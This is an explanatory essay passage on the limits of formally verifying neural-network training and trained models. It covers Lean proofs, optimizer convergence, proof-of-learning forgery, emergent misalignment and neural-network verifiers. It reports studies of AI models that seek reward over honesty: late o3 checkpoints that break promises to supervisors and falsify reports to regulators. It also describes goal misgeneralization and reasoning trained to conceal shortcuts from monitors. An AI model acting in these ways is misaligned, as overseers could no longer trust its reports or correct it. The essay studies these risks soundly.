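Its theorem about FlashAttention, a fast way of computing attention, is more modest than it first appears. Ordinary attention builds a table that compares every word with every other, which takes a lot of memory for long texts. FlashAttention works through the table in small tiles and keeps running totals, rescaling them as each new tile arrives. TorchLean's theorem is

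$$\text{flashAttention}(\text{cfg}, \text{ctx}) = \text{scaledDotProductAttention}(\text{ctx}),$$

where cfg holds the tile sizes and ctx everything else. But the definition on the left ignores the tile sizes. In the simplified listing that George and colleagues give, it is ordinary attention under another name, and the whole proof is the word "rfl", which tells Lean that the two sides are equal by definition. The theorem fixes what any fast version ought to compute. It doesn't show that the running totals in a real tiled program come out right, and George and colleagues are explicit about this.

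The real tiled program runs on a GPU, the kind of chip used to train almost all large networks. Lean doesn't check GPU code. George and colleagues test that code against the specification and treat the agreement as an assumption, so the code remains in the trusted base. Comparing the two is difficult partly because rounding makes the result depend on the order of additions. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 is 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 is 1. GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order on each run.

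George and colleagues also wrote an exact model of 32-bit arithmetic in Lean, so that theorems can account for rounding. One stage of training a small controller took about 1,212 seconds under this model, some 80,000 times as long as the roughly 0.015 seconds it took in PyTorch. Nobody has yet proved that any actual chip behaves like the model.

### What it means for an optimizer to be correct

Once the training code has a gradient, the optimizer uses it to change the parameters. The simplest optimizer is stochastic gradient descent:

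$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t.$$

Here gₜ is the gradient on a randomly chosen batch of data, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Programmers can prove that their code applies this rule, but the specification is almost the same as the code. Such a proof is easy, and it catches mistakes like a plus sign in place of the minus, which would make the model steadily worse.

Adam, a standard choice for large networks, has more room for mistakes. It keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and divides one by the square root of the other. Leaving out a small correction for the early steps, the rule for each parameter is

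$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t, \quad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) g_t^2, \quad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \varepsilon},$$

where β₁ and β₂ control how quickly the averages forget, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. TorchLean includes Adam and six other optimizers. Lean's type checker ensures that each block of parameters meets a gradient of the same shape, but George and colleagues' summary of what they have proved contains no theorem about any of the seven.

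A more ambitious claim is that the optimizer converges, meaning that it eventually settles somewhere good. This is a theorem about the rule and the loss together, and it needs assumptions about the loss. The usual one is smoothness: moving the parameters a distance d changes the gradient by at most K × d, for some fixed number K. If the gradients are exact, the loss L is never negative and η is at most 1/K, then every step of gradient descent satisfies

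$$L(\theta_{t+1}) \le L(\theta_t) - \frac{\eta}{2}\,\|\nabla L(\theta_t)\|^2.$$

So the loss falls at every step unless the gradient is already zero. Adding up T steps shows that at some point the squared size of the gradient was at most 2L(θ₀)/(ηT), a bound that shrinks towards zero as training goes on. A small gradient doesn't guarantee a small loss, though. To guarantee that, proofs usually also assume convexity, which roughly means that the loss is shaped like a single bowl.

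Even tiny neural networks fail these conditions. Take a network with two weights, a and b, that multiplies its input by a and then by b. If the target output for an input of 1 is 1, the squared loss is (ab − 1)². This loss is 0 when both weights are 1 or both are −1, but it is 1 at the midpoint, where both are 0, so it isn't convex. The gradient at that midpoint is zero, so gradient descent that starts there never moves. The loss also fails the smoothness condition, because its curvature in the direction of a is 2b², which exceeds any fixed K when b is large enough. Large networks have the same problems because they also multiply weights together across layers, and those that use ReLU have corners where the gradient jumps.

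A smoothness condition can still hold within a limited region, and large networks train well in practice. But developers choose learning rates mostly by experiment, and the standard theorems don't explain why the trained networks perform so well.

Adam can fail to find the minimum even when the loss is convex. Suppose x can take any value from −1 to 1, and its gradients repeat in the cycle 3, −1, −1. They add up to 1, so over a full cycle the loss rises with x and the best value is −1. Gradient descent moves x toward −1. Adam shrinks large gradients more than small ones. With β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1, it turns the cycle into roughly 1.05, −0.76 and −0.97, which add up to −0.68. Adam therefore moves x the other way and ends at 1, the worst value.

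Reddi, Kale and Kumar published this kind of example in 2018, in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, and identified the mistake in the original convergence proof by Adam's inventors. A proof assistant would have rejected that proof. The value 0.1 is far lower than anyone would normally use for β₂, but they also showed that for any fixed settings in the normal range, there is a convex problem on which Adam fails to converge to the optimum. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025), which characterises when Adam converges, cites later proofs of both convergence and non-convergence, including a proof of non-convergence for learning rates that don't shrink towards zero.

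Researchers have begun to check such results by machine. *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026) presents an automated system that produced 7,384 lines of Lean about one accelerated version of gradient descent, which Lean checked in 155 seconds. *ProofLoom* (2026) addresses research-level results in stochastic optimization. Machine checking should catch mistakes like the one in the original Adam proof, but it won't make the theorems apply to networks that don't meet the theorems' assumptions.

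### Showing that a training run took place

Verified training code is of little use as evidence if nobody can tell whether a developer ran it. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to check. During training, the developer saves the parameters at intervals and records which batches of data it used between saves. A verifier later picks some of these intervals, reruns the training from the parameters saved at the start of each, and checks that the result is close to the parameters saved at the end. Rounding prevents an exact match.

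Despite its name, proof-of-learning provides evidence from spot checks, not a mathematical proof about every case. Jia and colleagues intended it for settling disputes over who owns a model and for checking work done on other people's computers. They argued that forging a training log for an existing model would take at least as much computation as training it.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, refuted this within the year. Their forger chooses the intermediate models, then adjusts data points until training on them leads from each model to the next, much as attackers alter an image slightly to make a network misclassify it. The forged log passed the check and took significantly less computation than honest training. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes another forgery, for use when the verifier reruns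 only the largest updates. The forger does real training for those updates and fills in the rest by moving in a straight line from one set of parameters to another. Each filled-in step takes about a third of the computation of a genuine one.

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, make forgery harder. The developer has to commit to each batch of saved parameters, by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of them, before anyone draws the segments to be rerun. If a fraction s of the segments is fabricated and the verifier reruns k of them, the chance of catching the forger is at least

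$$1 - (1-s)^k.$$

If a tenth of a training run is fabricated, 44 checks detect the fabrication 99% of the time, but if only one segment in 10,000 is fabricated, they detect it less than 1% of the time. This is worrying for safety because planting a hidden behaviour in a model might require tampering with only a small part of its training. Nguyen and colleagues tested SciCheck on networks with up to 500,000 parameters, while large language models have billions. Verifying a model took at least one and a half times as much computation as training it again.

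In principle, a cryptographic proof could replace the spot checks and cover the entire training run without revealing the data or the parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this "prohibitively expensive at Transformer scale" (transformers are the design behind today's language models). It instead certifies the finished model's loss on a set of test sequences.

A reliable proof of training that took little computation would still be valuable. An inspector could use one to confirm that a developer had kept a promise to leave research on making viruses more contagious out of the training data, or that a model's parameters came from the verified code. The inspector would have to decide separately whether the declared data were harmless.

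### An accidental penalty

Training can go seriously wrong even when the gradients are computed correctly. Suppose a developer penalises a model for taking shortcuts, such as passing a test without solving the problem, but accidentally applies the penalty to the model's written reasoning too, the text it produces while working towards an answer. The model could then lower its penalty by no longer mentioning its shortcuts, while still taking them. This would make the model harder to monitor by reading its reasoning.

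Certigrad's theorem could hold throughout a run like this. The loss is one of its inputs, and it guarantees correct gradients for whatever loss the programmer supplies, including one with a misplaced penalty. But a specification of the training set-up might catch the mistake. Write p(r, a) for the penalty on a model that reasons r and then acts a. The requirement is that changing only the reasoning never changes the penalty:

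$$p(r, a) = p(r', a) \quad \text{for all } r, r' \text{ and } a.$$

The requirement that the penalty not depend on the model's reasoning can be stated in one line, without difficult concepts. If another model assigns the penalty, engineers only have to prove that the surrounding code never passes the reasoning to that model, not anything about how it judges. Such a proof would cost little, and it seems well worth having for runs that cost millions of dollars. It wouldn't remove all pressure on the reasoning, because training on actions also changes the parameters that produce the text before them. Somebody also has to think of the requirement before it can be proved.

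A requirement like this one can be short because it concerns only how the training code passes information around. The theorems about training are similarly limited, and cover graphs, losses, gradients and update rules. The training data appear in these theorems only as arrays of numbers, and in a proof-of-learning log as a list of batches. The theorems don't represent what the data describe, what the model learns from them, or how anyone will use the model. The gradient theorems would still hold if a developer replaced a training set of cookbooks with one of bomb-making manuals.

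## Why does correct training code not imply a safe model?

Theorems about training code hold whatever the data describe, and this alone is enough to show that they can't guarantee a safe model. The argument goes as follows:

1. A specification of training code holds for every dataset and every loss that the code accepts.
2. So if it implies something about the trained model without mentioning the data, that must be true of every model the code can produce.
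3. With enough computation, some dataset and loss that the code accepts produce a dangerous model.
4. So the specification does not imply that the trained model is safe.

In symbols, write T(D, L) for the model that the code produces from dataset D and loss L, and Φ for whatever the proof establishes about the three of them. Then

$$\forall D, L:\ \Phi\big(D, L, T(D, L)\big), \qquad\text{but}\qquad \exists D^*, L^*:\ T(D^*, L^*)\ \text{is dangerous.}$$

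The first premise is hard to dispute, because verified training code is valuable for its generality. Selsam and colleagues proved their gradient theorem for every model that users can build from Certigrad's operations, and nobody would want to redo the proof for each new dataset. An engineer could write training code that rejects some datasets, but would need a precise rule for which ones, which raises the problem of defining danger. The second premise is true by logic alone. A small example leads to a proof of most of the premise about dangerous models, so that part doesn't need evidence.

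### A model with one parameter

Take a model with a single parameter w, which starts at 0. The model multiplies its input by w, and the training data consist of one example, with input x = 1 and a target output y. The loss is half the squared error, ½(w − y)², so the gradient is w − y. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent follows the rule

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - 0.1\,(w_t - y).$$

If the target is +1, the first three steps take w to 0.1, 0.19 and 0.271, and w keeps approaching +1. If the target is −1, w takes the same values with the sign reversed and approaches −1. Suppose that when someone asks for help making a nerve agent, the model refuses if its output is positive and complies if its output is negative. The two runs then produce models that do opposite things, although the only difference between the runs is a minus sign in the data.

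One proof covers both runs. In fact, this model is simple enough for a much stronger theorem than anyone has for a real network. For every target y and every number of steps t,

$$w_t = y\,(1 - 0.9^t).$$

So w always converges to the target, and after 50 steps it is within 1% of it. The theorem guarantees the same convergence if the target is −1, and a faster optimizer would only reach −1 sooner.

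If we add the fact that y is +1, the theorem implies that the model will end up refusing. But that fact is about the data, and it helps only because the example stipulates that a positive output means refusal. Nobody can interpret a language model's billions of parameters in this way.

The example extends to a network of any size. Let θ* be any setting of the network's parameters, and let the loss be ½‖θ − θ*‖², half the squared distance from that setting. The gradient is θ − θ*, so each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap, as with w. The standard convergence theorems apply to this loss because it is smooth and convex, although they don't apply to the losses people use in practice. So if even one setting of a network's parameters makes it dangerous, correct training code can provably bring the network as close to that setting as anyone likes.

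Nobody would build a dangerous model this way, because they would already need to have θ*. But the example shows that better theorems about optimizers won't help with the problem.

People can also keep training a finished model, which can change its behavior even though the code is still correct. If w starts at +1 and the new target is −1, w drops below 0 on the seventh step, and a model that refused now complies.

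### The same method with different data

Some of the clearest evidence from real models comes from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several language models on examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with code that contains security holes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also behaved in toxic and otherwise troubling ways on general prompts. This effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model.

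Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models on two comparison datasets. In one, the assistant wrote secure code. In the other, it wrote insecure code, but the user asked for it as teaching material. Neither dataset had the broad effect. The teaching dataset is the more interesting comparison because it changes the reason for the request but keeps the code insecure. A filter that checked only the code couldn't have separated the harmful dataset from this harmless one. A theorem about the fine-tuning code would have been equally true of all these models.

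*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) cites a 2025 paper in which MacDiarmid and colleagues also found emergent misalignment, in models that had learned to cheat for reward. But *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which studies what happens when researchers reward misbehaviour in models already trained to have a particular character, reports egregious emergent misalignment at 0.5% or less after every kind of training tested. So the insecure-code result doesn't generalise to all models and all bad rewards, but developers can't count on the effect being absent either. Training with correct gradients can lead to either outcome.

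The same study also found changes that the rewards did not encourage. Its models had learned to prefer American options and to prefer cheese. The cheese preference mostly survived later training, but the pro-American preference often weakened, even when nothing in the new rewards discouraged it. After ordinary training on coding tasks, the pro-American preference was 59.5% in one version of the model and 77.0% in another.

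Soubki and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled experiment, in which even the reward stayed the same. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic problems such as (36 + 22) × 6. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a program scores them, and the training code makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each problem came with a hint, for example that another person had suggested answer D. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct.

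The researchers trained models with hints that were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and trained others without hints. Each run consisted of 100 updates with 16 new problems each, using matching problems across the conditions. The researchers then tested every model on 512 problems with wrong hints, and swapped one wrong hint for another to see whether the answers followed the new hint.

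Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Models trained with worse hints, or none, were almost unaffected by them. With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, so copying it earns no extra reward. A hint that is right half the time beats guessing, and copying may be easier than arithmetic for a very small model. The result is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever a user suggests. The reward was correct in every condition and made no reference to hints.

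### When the reward is right and the goal is wrong

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an AI system may pursue an unwanted goal even when its specification is correct. By "specification" they meant the training objective, such as a reward, not a statement for a proof assistant to check, but the problem is much the same for both kinds of specification.

The usual example is an agent that plays a video game and receives a reward if and only if it collects a coin. The reward was specified correctly, but during training the coin was at the end of the level. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains, the agent learned to go to the end of the level rather than to collect the coin. This made no difference until the coin was placed elsewhere.

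Two parameters are enough to reproduce this. Let c be the direction of the coin and e the direction of the level's end, with +1 for right and −1 for left. The agent computes uc + ve, where u and v are its parameters, and moves right if the result is positive and left if it is negative. In training, the coin and the end are both on the right and the target is +1, so the loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(u + v - 1)^2.$$

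Any u and v that add up to 1 bring this loss to zero. With u = 1 and v = 0 the agent goes for the coin, and with u = 0 and v = 1 it ignores the coin and heads for the end. The starting values determine which agent training produces, because the gradient is the same for both parameters, so each step changes them equally and their difference stays fixed. If they start at u = 0.5 and v = −0.5, training produces the agent that goes for the coin. If those values are swapped, it produces the one that ignores it. Real training code usually draws the starting values at random.

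*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes this failure from ordinary incompetence in unfamiliar situations. Better predictions will improve an agent that plans badly because it mispredicts its surroundings, but they may help an agent that has learned the wrong goal achieve that goal more reliably.

Since 2022, researchers have found signs that large language models can learn to pursue reward itself, which is a more worrying wrong goal. In reinforcement learning, a program called the grader scores the model's answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to satisfy the grader behaves exactly like one that tries to do what the developers want. Both get the same scores, so training doesn't favour either.

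Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, devised a way to measure how reward-seeking a model is. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and transcripts, in which the grader prefers one thing and some other authority prefers the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents describe what each authority wants but not what any AI does, so the model can't simply copy behaviour described in them. The researchers then gave both copies the same tasks. The more closely the copies' behaviour followed the grader's supposed preference, the more reward-seeking they judged the model to be.

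They first tested the method on three models they had trained, each to please a known authority (the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership). It mostly identified the right authority, but did worse on the model trained to please users.

They then applied it to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a particular file-editing tool, and then has to choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. Højmark and colleagues measured how often it broke the promise:

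| Checkpoint | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. Late in training, the model mostly kept its word when it had learned that the grader liked honesty, and mostly broke it when it had learned that only the leadership did. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar result.

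The researchers also looked at arbitrary choices, such as whether the model writes single or double quotation marks in its code. Across 14 coding evaluations, the late checkpoint followed the grader's preferences more than the early one did. The two checkpoints differed comparatively little on conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and EU law, so the late checkpoint wasn't just better at absorbing documents. The trend was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the others.

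The effect may not be universal either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, written during a training course, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 result using checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. One failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. Højmark and colleagues themselves found large differences between models. Training that rewarded cheating raised the grader's average influence on one coding-style choice from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

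A proof that o3's training code computed every gradient correctly would have held at all four checkpoints.

### Fixing the data and the random seed

It is fair to object that a developer trains the deployed model on only one dataset, with one loss and one random seed (the number that determines all of a program's random choices). If these are fixed, along with the order of additions, which affects rounding, the training code can produce only one model. "This model never explains how to make a nerve agent" is then a claim about a single computation, and someone might prove it without proving anything about other datasets.

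This does escape the argument, which was about proofs that hold for all data, but the computation is enormous. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every piece of text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion pieces of text would therefore need around 6 × 10²⁴ operations. In the one-parameter example, the formula y(1 − 0.9ᵗ) gives the result without running every step. No such formula is known for a large network, so people have to run the training to find out which parameters it produces. Once they have done that, they may as well start the proof from the finished parameters, which makes it a proof about the trained model that doesn't involve the training code.

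*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) gives some idea of how much the seed can matter. Zhong trained the small model Qwen3.5-2B with 60 different seeds, from the same starting point and on the same 2,400 prompts in the same order. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9. The results ranged from a model that claimed human-like feelings to a Party loyalist, and one run ended in hyphenated nonsense. Zhong calls this a toy project, and letting a model reward itself probably exaggerates the differences, because an early accident can affect all the later rewards. Training with a fixed reward should be more predictable, but we still can't assume that the data alone determine a model's character.

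Even if the training data and random seed are fixed, the safety property still has to be defined. The claim that a model won't explain how to make nerve agents sounds definite, but proving it in a proof assistant would require an exact definition of which strings of text count as an explanation.

### Bounds on average error

Statistical learning theory offers guarantees about trained models that avoid the need to follow the computation. Suppose that a model's answer to each example is either right or wrong, and that the n training examples are independent draws from some source. Let H be the set of all models that training could produce. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model h in H satisfies

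$$\text{error}(h) \;\le\; \text{training error}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where error(h) is the model's average error on new examples from the same source. The bound holds for any optimizer, even a faulty one.

For large networks, this version of the bound is weak. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has so many possible settings that ln|H| is about 11 billion. Until n exceeds roughly 5.5 billion independent examples, the bound allows an error rate above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Researchers have found sharper versions, but testing the finished model on fresh examples is simpler and gives a much better bound, because the bound then has to cover only one model. If the model makes no mistakes on a million fresh examples, we can be 99.9% confident that its error rate is below about 7 in a million.

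That guarantee would be enough for many purposes, but a service that answers a billion questions a day could make nearly 7,000 mistakes daily and still meet it. A low average error rate offers little reassurance if one of those mistakes could help someone kill thousands of people.

The bound also applies only to new examples from the same source as the old ones. The agent that runs past the coin makes no errors on levels where the coin is at the end, and a learning bound would correctly predict that it will keep making very few on similar levels. The bound gives no information about levels where the coin is somewhere else. Attackers also look for the questions on which the model does worst, rather than drawing them at random. And if a model's honesty depends on what it thinks the grader rewards, as it seems to in the late o3 checkpoint, the model could pass a million tests in which honesty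 is rewarded, and the results wouldn't show how it behaves when honesty isn't rewarded.

### Predicting what training will teach

A good theory of training might let developers predict a model's traits from its data and rewards, including traits that appear only in new situations. Soubki and colleagues take a step toward such a theory using an equation from evolutionary biology, and they compare training with breeding. Starting in 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes selected only for tameness, and within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and curled tails.

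Suppose s gives each answer a score for some trait, such as 1 if it follows the hint and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the factor by which a training step changes the probability of that answer. If the score of a given answer never changes, the average level T of the trait changes by

$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

The covariance is positive when answers with the trait tend to become more likely. For example, suppose half of a model's answers follow the hint. If one training step makes each of those answers 1.1 times as likely and each other answer 0.9 times as likely, the covariance is 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.05, and the share that follow the hint rises from 50% to 55%. The reward doesn't appear in the equation, so a trait can spread without being rewarded if it tends to occur in answers that training makes more likely.

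In the hint experiment, the equation accounted for the change in sycophancy to within 0.033, on a scale where 1 means the answers always follow the hint. But calculating ω requires the model's probabilities both before and after the step, so Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for changes, not forecast them. They also suggest reducing an unwanted trait by subtracting a penalty for it from the reward, which requires someone to have identified the trait and found a way to score it.

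*Physics of RL*, a post that presents a simplified mathematical model of reinforcement learning, predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose an AI model trains on 100 kinds of task in equal amounts. A trick that works on only one kind is practised in a hundredth of the training, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards could be useful throughout. In the simplified model, this habit can become dominant even if it starts out very rare, provided that training is varied enough, the habit gives an advantage on average, and it carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The post acknowledges several unrealistic assumptions, including that getting better at a task in the ordinary way is no help to a model that reasons about the grader. It proposes experiments to test the idea but doesn't report any.

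*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and reports tests of it on real language models.

If the forecast about varied training holds up, it matters a good deal, because developers also use varied training to make models more broadly capable. They could use the forecast to decide when to look for reward-seeking and perhaps how to design training that discourages it. But it is far from a guarantee, because it concerns which traits become more common, whereas a guarantee would have to limit how often a model does something harmful, including on inputs that nobody has tried. Experiments can make a regularity like this very credible, but a proof that relied on it would have to assume it. Trait Selection Decomposition also works only for traits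 that someone has defined well enough to measure, so developers can't use it to detect a harmful trait that nobody has thought of.

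## Can the trained model be verified instead?

A finished network is a fixed calculation, and the properties that people try to prove about it usually have the same form. For every input x in a region X, the network's output f(x) lies in a region Y:

$$\forall x \in X:\ f(x) \in Y.$$

For a network that controls a car's brakes, X might be all sensor readings that show an obstacle within ten metres, and Y all outputs that apply the brakes. X contains too many readings to test one by one, so a verifier works out which outputs the network can produce from all of X at once.

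### Bounding the output

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two ReLU neurons:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, 2x - 1), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2.$$

Suppose the output y must never exceed 0.6. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates a lower and an upper bound for every number the network computes. Since x is between −1 and 1, h₁ is between 0 and 1. Since 2x − 1 is between −3 and 1, h₂ is also between 0 and 1. So y is at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 1 − 0 = 1.

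These bounds are correct, but they don't prove the property, because 1 is more than 0.6. The property is still true. For y to reach 1, h₁ would have to be 1 while h₂ was 0, so x would have to be both 1 and at most 0.5. The method doesn't rule this out because it treats the two neurons as if they had separate inputs. Urban and Miné call this kind of failure a false alarm. A sound method can raise false alarms because soundness only guarantees that it never accepts a false property.

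The CROWN family of methods gets tighter bounds by using straight lines instead of fixed numbers, which keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. In the example, h₁ is never above the line (x + 1)/2, and h₂ is never below the line (2x − 1)/4. Therefore

$$y \;\le\; \frac{x+1}{2} - \frac{2x-1}{4} \;=\; \frac{3}{4}.$$

This is better than 1 but still more than 0.6, and no other choice of lines does better here.

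An exact method splits the problem into cases. If x is at most 0.5, then h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 0.5, so y is at most 0.5. If x is at least 0.5, then y = x − (2x − 1) = 1 − x, which is also at most 0.5, so the property holds. The best verifiers use a procedure called branch and bound, which calculates bounds first and splits into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

Splitting can take a very long time, because n ReLU neurons can be on or off in up to 2ⁿ combinations. Francobaldi and Lombardi (2024) point out in *SMLE* that exact verification is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case.

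### Collision avoidance

The classic success in verifying trained networks is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and scores five possible pieces of advice. The aircraft follows the advice with the lowest score. One property to verify is that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

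Katz and colleagues published the original verification in 2017. Each network has only 300 neurons, but these can be on or off in up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations. Some properties took seconds to check, some took days, and some checks never finished. The benchmark is now easy. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved that the property held in 139 and found counterexamples in the other 47.

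ACAS Xu suits this approach well. Its inputs are physical quantities such as distances and angles, and there are only five possible pieces of advice, so aviation experts could write down what the networks should do. The proofs assume that the five input values are correct, so they don't cover a faulty sensor.

### How far verification scales

The 2026 competition included much larger networks. The table gives some of the results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN.

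| Networks | Parameters | Property | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence doesn't change its label | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Rules about turning advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to an image don't change its label | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Tiny changes to an image don't change its label | 139 | 38 | 23 |
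| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to chosen pixels don't change the label | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tool proved every property of VGGNet16 but left 77 of the 200 vision transformer properties unsettled, although those networks are about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers are harder to verify because their calculations are more complicated. The benchmark's designers had already reduced the number of layers to make verification feasible, and these networks label only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

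Current language models are also transformers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion parameters, and the largest open models have around a trillion, about 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) called model weights "completely intractable to reason about", even for a model with only a few billion parameters.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, have since reported what they believe is the first verification of a whole network the size of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. They prove that the model's prediction of the next word stays the same when its input changes slightly. The changes are made to the embedding, the list of numbers that represents each piece of text inside the model. They are only about 3–7% of the size needed to turn one piece of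 text into another, so the proof covers just one actual text, the original. A proof that a model never does something would have to cover every possible prompt, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces, there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts that are 20 pieces long.

The GPT-2 result also relies on an error estimate that Zhang and colleagues obtained by sampling and then doubled for safety, so it isn't a full proof. A search for counterexamples found none.

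Better methods may well ease the problem of scale. Interval bound propagation can already run on a very large model, because it takes little more computation than running the model twice. But its bounds get looser with every layer. If each layer doubled the gap between the lowest and highest values, 50 layers would multiply it by about 10¹⁵. Researchers therefore need methods that give tighter bounds with a similar amount of computation, and AI may help to find them. Two researchers using Anthropic's Claude Code took two months to create Vibecheck, the verifier that came second in the competition. It scored almost as highly as the winner and made no recorded errors in the main track.

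Eight of the 13 tools made at least one error there, such as accepting a false property or reporting a counterexample that didn't work. The winner made one error. A verifier is part of the trusted base unless it produces a proof that a separate program can check, and the organisers hope to require such proofs eventually. George and colleagues already use Lean to check some CROWN-type bounds. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, as Certigrad's proof did.

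### Building the property in

Developers can avoid much of the difficulty by designing a network so that it cannot violate the property. Suppose a network recommends drug doses and must never recommend more than 10 milligrams. If its last step replaces any larger number with 10, the property holds regardless of the network's size or what it has learned.

Francobaldi and Lombardi extend this idea to properties of the form "if the input satisfies Q, the output satisfies R". They divide a network into a large, complicated part and a simple final layer, and insert a step between them that keeps the large part's outputs within limits. Two small models, trained along with the rest, set these limits for each input. The verifier can then ignore the large part and check only the limits and the final layer.

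For example, suppose the required property is that the output never exceeds 10. The large part produces a single number, the added step keeps it between 0 and 5, and the final layer doubles it, so the property holds. If a training step changes the doubling to tripling, the output could reach 15. The training method then looks for the smallest correction to the final layer that restores the property, which here means changing the 3 back to a 2. The method makes a correction like this after every training step and runs a longer series of corrections at the end. If the verifier then finds no counterexample, the property is guaranteed for every input, apart from possible rounding errors.

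In Francobaldi and Lombardi's tests, this made the models slightly less accurate. The computation needed for the corrections depends very little on the size of the large part, so the method could in principle work with much bigger networks. But the developer still has to write down Q and R. The tests used linear inequalities and labels that exclude each other.

### Tasks without a definition

For many tasks people give to neural networks, nobody can write down R. To prove that a car's vision system recognises pedestrians, engineers would need a formal definition of which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, including someone half hidden behind a van or a child in a dinosaur costume. No such definition exists, and people use machine learning for this task largely because they can't write one. A hand-written program that recognised pedestrians would have the same problem.

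The image properties in the competition avoid this problem by starting from a picture that a person has already labelled. They require the network to give the same answer when the picture changes slightly. This requirement is useful, but it doesn't cover unlabelled pictures, and a network that labels every picture "road" would meet it.

Engineers can sometimes specify the whole system instead, without referring to pixels, as in "the car keeps at least two metres away from every person and object". But proving this property requires a mathematical model of the street, the camera and everyone nearby. If the model allows other drivers to do anything, it includes drivers who steer straight into the car, and the property is false. If it restricts them, the proof depends on real drivers obeying the restrictions.

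Language is at least as difficult. The text classifiers in the competition flag requests for medical advice and questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. Before each proof, a separate language model turns sentences into lists of 30 numbers. The designers generated rewordings of a sentence and drew the smallest box containing the resulting points, and the verifier checked whether every point in the box got the same label. Other rewordings may fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers. Even so, 61% of the properties were false.

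A few inequalities can describe the region of outputs that counts as bad advice from ACAS Xu, but a language model's harmful answers don't form a fixed region. The same instructions could appear in French, in a cipher or spread over several replies, and adding the word "never" can turn a dangerous instruction into a safety warning. A developer could easily prove that a model never prints one particular sentence, but the model could still give the same information in different words.

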